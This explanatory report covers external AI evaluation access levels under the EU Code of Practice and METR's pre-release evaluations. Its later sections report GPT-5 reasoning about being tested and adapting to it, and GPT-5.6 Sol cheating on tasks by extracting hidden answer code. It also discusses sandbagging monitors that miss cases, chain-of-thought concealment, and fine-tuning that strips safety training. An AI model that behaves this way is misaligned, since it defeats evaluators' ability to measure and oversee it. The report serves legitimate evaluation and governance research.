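# Black-box access with minimal information as a baseline for external AI assurance, and when it is enough

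## External assurance and the kinds of access it rests on

External AI assurance is justified confidence in a claim about an AI model's safety, based on work by people independent of the company that built the model. The claim may be narrow (this chatbot will not help a novice make a chemical weapon) or broad (the company tests its models as thoroughly as it promised to). Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models for dangerous capabilities before release. Often they also bring in external evaluators, which may be government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. What these evaluators can find depends on what the developer lets them see and do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators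 who can often only send a model questions and read its answers, who know little about how the developer made it, and who have days rather than weeks for the work.

A developer knows its own model better than any outside evaluator does, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on the developer's word alone. First, no team can foresee every risk outside its own expertise, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, the company that must judge whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outside testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has already found safety issues before release that developers then fixed.

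Outside evaluators may be free of the developer's conflict of interest, as Brundage and colleagues point out, but they often lack the access to judge the risk. Their independence isn't guaranteed either. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that evaluators may feel pressure not to insist on more access, and that companies can shop around for a lenient evaluator.

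### Evaluation, audit and assurance

Take the chatbot and the chemical weapon. An evaluator might put 200 questions about such weapons to the model and have a chemist grade the answers. That is an evaluation: a test of a model, which yields a measurement. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, to cover measurements of whole systems and of the organisations that run them.)

An audit covers the company as well as the model. A qualified outsider examines the company's activities, records and claims, and checks whether the claims are true and whether the company meets a given standard. In the weapons case, an auditor would want to know three things that nobody can learn by questioning the chatbot: whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether it followed its written policy when the results came in.

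Assurance is the confidence that people can reasonably have after an audit, and it comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lower levels the auditor trusts much of what the company says, while the highest level would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and they judge the top two not yet feasible.

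Casper and colleagues use "audit" for many kinds of structured evaluation, and much of what they discuss under that name is model testing. Their argument about access applies to both auditing and testing.

### Four kinds of access

The names for the kinds of access come from software testing, where a "black box" is a program whose code the tester cannot see. Casper and colleagues applied the scheme to AI and added a new category.

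With **black-box access**, an evaluator designs inputs, sends them to the model and studies the outputs. For the weapons check, that means asking outright, then asking again as a novelist doing research, in another language, or in twenty innocuous pieces. A program can write and send thousands of such prompts. The evaluator can also develop an attack on an openly available model and try it on this one, since attacks often transfer between models. If the chatbot refuses every time, the evaluator can't directly tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and withholds it. The refusals may also come from a separate filter, since many chatbots use filters to block suspicious questions and answers. Casper and colleagues note that plain black-box access does not let anyone study the filter and the model separately.

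**Grey-box access** adds a limited ability to see or act on a system's inner workings. A common addition is access to token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a chatbot begins a helpful answer to a weapons question one time in a thousand and otherwise refuses, an evaluator who draws 100 answers will see only refusals about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). An evaluator who can read the probabilities may spot the rare opening in a single query. The rest of that answer could still be useless, but the evaluator knows which opening to investigate.

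Another grey-box tool is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. The evaluator could train the chatbot on a few examples of answering questions it should refuse, then repeat the weapons questions. If the chatbot now gives good answers that so few examples could not have taught it, it probably already had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

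Researchers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that need white-box access or its equivalent. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only when the evaluator can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. This later classification is more practical because developers already sell the simpler kind of fine-tuning to customers through an interface.

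**White-box access** gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it handles a prompt) and its gradients (which indicate how a small change in any of these numbers would change the output). Instead of guessing at phrasings, the evaluator can use gradients to find the changes to a prompt that most raise the chance of a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The evaluator can also alter the activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for particular concepts in them.

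Probes can provide evidence that a model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against political flattery than any number of unobjectionable replies. A similar search for chemical-weapons knowledge would be harder to design. They also concede that the methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet explain in detail how a leading model works.

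A developer can give an evaluator white-box access without handing over the model's weights. It keeps the weights on its own servers and provides an interface through which the evaluator can run any operation on the model but cannot copy it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, though they class it as technically a very light form of grey-box access. In their comparison, it allows every technique for testing the model that full access allows, so evaluators can treat it as white-box access.

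**Outside-the-box access**, the category they added, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, documentation, and the findings of internal tests. In the weapons case, the files might show that the developer removed most of the relevant chemistry from the training data, or that it never tried to. They might also show that the company's own testers used role-play prompts at length but only in English, so an evaluator with just a week would know to start with other languages. The amount of information can vary enormously, from a model card (the short summary that developers publish with a model) to a full set of training records.

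### Information and time

The fourth category fits awkwardly with the other three, since an evaluator may have the documents with any degree of access to the model, or none. Charnock and colleagues deal with this by dividing access into three parts: what the evaluator can do to the model, what the evaluator knows about it, and how long the evaluator has. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe only the first part. They treat outside-the-box access as "model information", which they grade as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

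The time assessors have with a model should be a separate item in the list. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while Anthropic was preparing it for release in 2025. An assessor with only an afternoon would get little use from white-box access, and even less from a thousand pages of training records.

Charnock and colleagues think more of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. Access to the model's output probabilities reduces the number of answers an evaluator must sample, which helps when time is short. But some limits remain whatever else the developer provides. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a particular phrase that switches it into different behaviour. They write that finding a backdoor by querying the model is very hard, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. So readers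 learn very little from a developer's statement that "external experts tested the model" unless the developer also says what the experts could do, what they knew and how long they had.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities can produce false negatives and false positives. A false negative misses a dangerous capability or behaviour, as when evaluators find that a model gives no meaningful help with chemical weapons and somebody gets that help from it a month after release. A false positive overstates the danger. For example, a chatbot may produce a confident, technical-looking recipe that alarms the evaluator but would fail in any laboratory. False positives mostly harm the developer, whose product may be delayed or needlessly restricted, while false negatives can expose the public to a dangerous model that appears to have passed its evaluation. Charnock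 and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both errors, since evaluators with more time and context can repeat a suspicious test before they report it.

Much of the risk of a false negative comes from inadequate elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do or is inclined to do. Performance can rise with a better-worded prompt, a few worked examples, tools such as a web browser, or a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a task in steps. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a poor score alone whether the model is weak or the elicitation was inadequate.

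Expertise in prompting and fine-tuning sits mostly inside AI companies, so an outside evaluator may find more with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit of its models by METR, then called ARC Evals. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped METR to find more concerning behaviour if it had known the details of METR's approach. But an evaluator who relies on the developer to get the best performance from the model gives up some of the independence that made the evaluation valuable.

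### The EU Code

The EU published official but voluntary guidance on this, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code) applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI Act*, a commentary by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, which adds that companies outside the Code may prove their compliance by other means. The binding obligations come from the Act, not the Code, according to the law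 firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

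The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published that December. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that some of the requests dealt with independent external evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The same issue summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

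The EU Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as three levels of access. The lowest, Access Level 1 (AL1), combines black-box access with minimal information. They expect it to provide basic assurance and expose obvious vulnerabilities, and they suggest that it "might be suitable" for a minor update to an existing model or for a new model that poses low systemic risk. They do not say how minor the update or how low the risk must be, and they leave the conditions under which evaluators need deeper access to future research. What can AL1 access establish about a model, and for which releases is that enough?

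## What an evaluator gets at the lowest access level

AL1, the lowest access level, gives an evaluator considerably more than the phrase "black-box access with minimal information" suggests. Charnock and colleagues include five kinds of model access. The most basic is a black-box interface available before release. The evaluator also gets a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can turn the filters that screen questions and answers on or off. The other two are the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in its training.

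Suppose an evaluator puts the same 200 chemical-weapons questions to a chatbot in three set-ups. The customer version answers none of them. With the filters off, it answers 20. The helpful-only version, also with the filters off, answers those 20 and another 130, and a chemist finds most of the answers correct. This shows that the model has much of the knowledge, that refusal training blocks 130 answers, and that the filters block the other 20. An evaluator with only a customer account would see 200 refusals and could not tell how much the model knows or which safeguard blocked each answer.

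The chain of thought can help explain a blank or weak answer, because the model may write there that it knows the procedure but shouldn't give it. With checkpoints, the evaluator can ask earlier versions of the model the same questions and see roughly when the model acquired the knowledge or began refusing.

The information comes under four headings. On training data, the developer names the topics and sources it excluded, the dual-use topics it kept (such as toxicology, which has both medical and harmful uses) and the subjects that fine-tuning and safety training covered. It also provides the model specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave. On deployment, it shares the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's message, and lists the tools and permissions the model will have. If the model refuses a question, the evaluator can at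 least check whether the system prompt includes an instruction to refuse it.

The developer makes claims about its internal tests without sharing the supporting evidence, and a claim may be only a yes or a no. For example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's own. The developer also lists its safeguards and describes how its filters work and how well they perform.

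The table sets AL1 beside the two higher levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box interface before release; helpful-only versions; checkpoints; chains of thought; switch for input and output filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control of sampling; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
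| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; model specification; domains of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
| Deployment | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public configurations for tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffolding |
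| Internal tests | Assertions about the tests and their results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analyses of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; metrics for the filters; design of filters and refusal logic | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
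| Might suit | Minor updates; models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results |

AL1 gives the evaluator no access to the model's internals. It also omits the filters' responses, so the evaluator can turn a filter off but can't see how it classified a particular prompt. Granting AL1 is still risky because a helpful-only model will help a dishonest evaluator as readily as an honest one. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack.

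### Borderline cases

A customer account on a released product doesn't qualify as AL1. Charnock and colleagues place it below black-box access, in a category they call "no external access before deployment". The product's filters can hide how capable the model is, and query limits may leave the evaluator with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. Anything dangerous the evaluator finds is already on the market. This excludes much current testing from AL1, since Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

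An evaluator who gets an interface before release, with the filters still on, has black-box access but only one of AL1's five items. The evaluator can report any dangerous answers that get through. If none do, the evaluator has only the 200 refusals as evidence.

Whether a helpful-only model without its chain of thought meets AL1 depends on whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers. If it doesn't, the developer has nothing to hand over and has met the requirement as far as it can be met. If it does and the developer withholds the text, the access falls short of AL1. A developer might also offer a tidied summary of the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues specify the "raw" chain of thought in their list of access methods, but their table for AL1 lists only "CoT", so a developer could argue that a summary is enough. An evaluator looking for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming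 would want the raw text.

Token probabilities belong to AL2 because they are numbers from inside the model rather than part of its output. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have provided these probabilities, citing a 2023 OpenAI guide to using them. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all let users adjust some sampling settings, which determine how the model picks its next token. This makes the boundary between levels awkward in practice, because an ordinary customer may have some AL2 access while lacking most of AL1.

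Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixtures. They offer the scheme as a menu and tell companies that they need not provide the same level of access on every dimension. The label is therefore less informative than the specific items a company provides, and a company that reports "AL1 access" should say which of the five it provided.

### Where the levels don't line up

Charnock and colleagues grade each type of information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive in one table and assign information to AL1 in another, but the two tables don't match. AL1 includes three items that the grading table lists as "substantial": classification metrics for the safeguards (such as what share of harmful prompts a filter catches), the filters' architecture, and the filters' performance metrics. AL1 also omits a list of the kinds of incident the company tracks and the vulnerabilities it already knows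 about, which the grading table counts as minimal. If AL1 is read literally, an evaluator would learn how the filters work and how well they perform, but not which weaknesses the company has already found in them.

Charnock and colleagues include the extra safeguard information deliberately. They argue that the EU Code has external evaluators assess whether safeguards work, and that evaluators need "substantial information about safety mitigations" to do this. That is reasonable, but it means "minimal information" is the wrong name for what AL1 provides on safeguards.

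AL2, by contrast, is named for substantial information but adds nothing to AL1 on training data or safeguards. For training data, Charnock and colleagues explain that no frontier company appears to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. As a result, none of the three levels lists the middle grade of disclosure, which would include estimates of how much dual-use material got past the developer's data filters. An evaluator would want those estimates for a chatbot whose developer says it removed dangerous chemistry from the training data.

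The treatment of time is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 evaluators get "minimal time", not enough to repeat tests or design their own. But the table gives them at least 20 business days (four working weeks), and elsewhere the paper describes evaluations of one to three weeks as the short ones that find only obvious problems. A few lines after the remark about minimal time, they suggest that 20 business days is appropriate for methods that include "bespoke task suites", tests that evaluators design themselves. They also say AL2 has "longer evaluation windows", although its minimum is the same 20 days.

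The paper gives three reasons for expecting AL1 to find only obvious vulnerabilities: basic sampling techniques, limited information and insufficient time. The time limit disappears if the developer follows the table. Information is limited about training data and internal tests, but hardly about safeguards. AL1 therefore differs from AL2 mostly in what the evaluator can do with the model, above all whether they can fine-tune it and read its token probabilities. An evaluation that misses something because it lasted only five days did not meet the terms of AL1, so the miss shows the effect of a short deadline rather than the limits of AL1.

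### AL1 and the EU Code's minimum

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum access that signatories need to provide under the EU Code. They base this on three grades of practice from the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the text of the EU Code. They match AL1 to "best practice", which is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. They match AL2 to the "state of the art", the forefront of research, governance and technology, which by definition "goes beyond best practice". They match AL3 to "more innovative" methods, which go beyond the state of the art. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and it may come from any of the three grades.

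Charnock and colleagues base their claim that AL1 is best practice partly on what companies already do. They cite documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon to show that companies give evaluators black-box access before release. This supports the basic interface but not the 20 business days, since they also report that evaluators often get a week. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, says the body's members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their own. That doesn't establish that providing helpful-only models and filter switches is accepted practice.

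Charnock and colleagues infer the rest of the package from Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release. It requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, along with both versions' chains of thought where these exist. Models that are similarly safe to an accepted earlier one are exempt. Charnock and colleagues argue that if companies must provide this access after release, they likely need to provide it during the full risk assessment before release too, because the security risks and costs are likely similar.

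This is a fair argument by analogy, though it stretches to cover checkpoints, which Measure 3.5 doesn't mention. It is also a long way round. Appendix 3.4 deals directly with what evaluation teams should get during the full assessment, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same resources to external evaluators. The European Commission's text promises "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate", the chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. So the items that Charnock and colleagues infer from Measure 3.5 are already there. But the same sentence names activations, gradients and logits, which belong to AL3. (Token probabilities, which belong to AL2, would presumably come under its "other forms of raw model outputs".)

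The word "including" introduces the list in Appendix 3.4, and the glossary says that items introduced this way are to be read as "the minimum required". But "as appropriate" means that each item is required only if it is suitable and necessary for the assessment. A signatory therefore need not provide activations for a question-and-answer test, but would find it harder to refuse them to an evaluator who needs a probe to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Appendix 3.4 also lets signatories consider the security risks of deeper access, but it requires them to take appropriate security measures rather than giving them a general excuse to refuse.

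Appendix 3.2 is harder to reconcile with AL1. Evaluations under the EU Code, including external ones, must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". If AL1 is only best practice, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, AL1 may not be enough. A defender of AL1 could answer that the quality of elicitation is separate from the depth of access. The appendix's examples of elicitation techniques include better prompts, scaffolding, tools and more computing time per answer, all of which an AL1 evaluator can use. Fine-tuning is the only example unavailable at AL1, and because it is only an example, an evaluation might count as state-of-the-art without it.

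That answer works only for some models. Appendix 3.2 also requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. If the developer sells fine-tuning, a customer who wants a chemical weapon can train away the chatbot's refusals, which an AL1 evaluator can't do. AL1 then falls short of the EU Code's standard unless fine-tuning makes no difference to the risk in question, and somebody would have to fine-tune the model to find that out.

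The first recital supports the same conclusion. Recitals explain how to read the commitments that follow, and in this one signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. AL1 can therefore be enough when black-box testing conclusively rules out that risk, but the developer can't assume beforehand that it will.

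Charnock and colleagues hedge their claim. They write that best practice, or even the state of the art, is "not necessarily sufficient" to comply with the EU Code, that the Code's text leaves room for disagreement about which access is appropriate, and that they relied on public information about what companies provide. They also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, with little added security risk. Their paper interprets an ambiguous document and does not show that AL1 satisfies the law. The wording of Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 suggests that their interpretation is too lenient for many of the models the EU Code covers.

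The Commission has sought much deeper access for its own investigations. The AI Act refers to access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In an April comment, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules that would spell this out as access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever levels of access the provider gives its own employees. The draft concerns the Commission's powers, so it can't settle what access company-appointed evaluators should get, but it suggests that the EU doesn't regard black-box testing as enough for a regulator.

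### Two other minimums with similar names

AL1, the lowest access level, describes what a developer lets an evaluator do. It is easily confused with AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower assurance levels, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. To reach AAL-2, they need more non-public information, must rely less on the company's claims, and must examine risks across the whole company.

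Brundage and colleagues do not tie AAL-1 to black-box tools. They want access to be proportionate to the audit's scope and the assurance it aims for, and the access they propose includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes AAL-1 as involving some third-party testing with limited access, much like existing external evaluations. Brundage and colleagues call it "the peak of current practices", which may involve more access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues built AL2 largely from kinds of access that companies have already granted to someone at some point, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. An evaluation at the peak of current practice could therefore have AL2 access to the model and still give only AAL-1 assurance, because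 the evaluators had to trust the company on everything else.

The AEF-1 standard, which Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations but does not define a ladder of access levels. Under the standard, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities, and letting them fine-tune the model if its users can. The standard was designed for third parties who test developers' systems, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found it an imperfect fit for some of the other evaluation projects it examined.

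AEF-1 ties access to the question, so it can require more or less access than AL1. If the claim is only that the finished chatbot refuses 200 particular questions about chemical weapons, an interface with the filters on could be enough, although it would fall well short of AL1. If the claim is that the model doesn't have the knowledge, and customers will be able to fine-tune it, the evaluator should be able to fine-tune it too, which goes beyond AL1. The evaluator may also need to be told about known vulnerabilities, which AL1 leaves out.

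The three documents share an author, Aidan Homewood of GovAI, a research organisation in London, but differ because they answer different questions. A company that advertises "level 1" testing, or testing "to the minimum standard", could be referring to any of them. RUSI (2026), a report by a British defence and security think tank with support from Google, proposes a shared framework for outside access to frontier models, starting with common language and access tiers.

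## What minimal information and short deadlines leave out

Two evaluators with the same access to a model can reach different conclusions if one knows more about how the developer built it or has two more weeks to work. Under AL1, developers need to provide only a few general statements for most kinds of information. These statements help, but evaluators can still make mistakes related to each kind.

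### Four mistakes that general statements allow

Suppose the chatbot's developer says that it excluded chemical-weapons material from the training data, and the chatbot then does badly on the evaluator's 200 questions. The model may still have learned the chemistry, because the developer's statement doesn't show how well the exclusion worked, and AL1 doesn't include estimates of what got past the filters. If the filter worked well in English but badly in Russian, an evaluator who asks only in English may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer's statement makes this mistake more likely, because it gives the evaluator a reason to stop looking.

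An evaluator who can read the system prompt is unlikely to mistake an instruction to refuse for a lack of ability. But a poor scaffold can also make a model look less able than it is, and the developer reveals the design of its own scaffold only at AL3. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though the comparison was preliminary and did not use quite the same tasks. An evaluator who had only the weaker scaffold would have measured a time horizon less than half as long for the same model.

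A developer may tell an evaluator only that its internal test results don't contradict the evaluator's, without saying how many tests it ran or how it ran them. Both may have used the same weak prompts, in which case the developer's agreement adds little evidence. Charnock and colleagues also mention developers who report results only with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

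An evaluator who receives only a list of safeguards may also overcount them. Suppose a developer lists refusal training, an input filter and an output filter, and both filters run on the same classifier. A would-be poisoner may then get past both with one disguised phrasing, but the evaluator may count them as separate barriers. An evaluator who also received the filters' design, which AL1 provides, could notice the shared classifier.

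### What METR took on trust about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks in 2025 testing gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR tentatively judged it unlikely that the model would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that it could sabotage AI development, strategically mislead researchers about its own abilities, or keep itself running outside human control ("rogue replication"). METR also concluded that these risks would probably remain unlikely after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to gpt-5-thinking.

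Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests, which put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (with a margin of error from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. OpenAI let METR read the chain of thought in some of the tests. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 attempts and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). When METR's staff read transcripts, they found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one transcript, it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

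METR acknowledged that these tests included no rigorous countermeasures against a model deliberately faking its results. It thought this was unlikely, partly because of written assertions that OpenAI provided at METR's request.

Of METR's conclusions, the one about sandbagging depended most on OpenAI's assertions. OpenAI said that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. If so, 789 clean transcripts are fairly good evidence that the model was not sandbagging. If training had instead penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to leave them out, and METR would have seen the same clean transcripts. An evaluator who can read the transcripts but not the training records can't tell the two cases apart.

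For research speed-ups and rogue replication, METR also needed OpenAI to assert that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR's tests show that the model could manage tasks of about two hours, but the conclusion that it couldn't manage far longer ones with better tools rests partly on OpenAI's assertions. The forecast about the next improvement also depended on OpenAI's assertion that the capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in "effective training compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which only OpenAI has the records to calculate.

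METR could not check these statements by querying the model. Three months later, it used a very similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wrote that it had assumed OpenAI's statements were true without independently verifying them. Readers of the GPT-5 report also can't see the exact wording. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a LessWrong comment that the public version omits the specific language of the "assurance checklist", but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

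The assertions were still useful. METR said that OpenAI's background information gave it much higher confidence than it had reached in earlier pre-release evaluations. A company also takes a risk when it puts a specific falsehood in writing, because a former employee may expose it. But several of the assertions cover only what OpenAI knew, so a company that had never investigated could truthfully make them. OpenAI said it had "no known evidence" that would directly contradict METR's results, knew of no techniques that would drastically raise the scores, and had "no particular reason" to think the chain of thought was harder to monitor than METR assumed.

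METR also got access late. It noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed, because a model can be stolen or do damage inside the company before it is released.

### Nine working days with a changing model

Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of that time, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 also fell short. Charnock and colleagues expect an evaluator with so little time to rely on public benchmarks and existing prompting tools. The evaluator may also be unable to fix and rerun a test that fails for technical reasons.

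METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an already short evaluation period can shrink. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI its list of questions the next day. It received a second version on 7 November and answers to the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version's results and said that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, its ninth working day with the model. The main results in the published report all came from after the bug warning.

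METR read the chain of thought in 81 transcripts this time and called the sample very limited. It used a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test, so the monitor might miss about a fifth of such cases even in the transcripts it covered.

Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations also have a drawback, since the model may change so much in 20 days that the results apply to a version nobody releases. METR had that problem in less than two weeks. A promise of 20 business days is therefore much more useful if the count starts when the evaluator receives the final version.

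### What evaluators got in 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also provided a guide to its coding scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This access resembles AL1, although METR mentions no earlier checkpoints and doesn't say how long the evaluation took.

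Despite its access, METR did not get an estimate of the model's 50% time horizon that it considered robust. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded those attempts. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own tests to do so. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

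METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. It also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and advised them not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

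Much of METR's other work that year went beyond testing a single model before release. It reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk of agents escaping the companies' control. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. METR also spent 11 weeks on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express covers in *How is Anthropic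 using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| What METR examined in 2026 | Access to models | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | Review of a document, not a test of the model | Unredacted report | Revised version dated 3 March; review published 12 March |
| Internal models at four companies (METR) | Internal models with chain of thought | Non-public evidence on control of agents | February–March |
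| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Final and "railfree" versions; raw chain of thought | Scaffold guide; questionnaire answers; benchmark scores; internal incidents | Not stated |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, with Redwood (CNA) | Test of the monitoring system | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | 21 July–11 August |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (The Indian Express) | Study of the company's research, not a model test | Internal data, staff polls and interviews | 11 weeks |

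### When one kind of access can stand in for another

A guide to the developer's scaffold may save an evaluator a week of trial and error, and Charnock and colleagues think richer information can partly make up for a short deadline in this way. Deeper model access can replace some information. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can look for suppressed capabilities rather than relying entirely on the developer's word that there are none. METR expected to need stronger elicitation of this kind as models came closer to dangerous levels of ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company that guards its training methods may find it easier to grant deeper model access than to share documents.

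Documents and testing can only partly replace each other. Documents cover only what the developer did and noticed. If nobody at the company has discovered that its chatbot can design a nerve agent, it won't be in the documents, and somebody has to test the model to find out.

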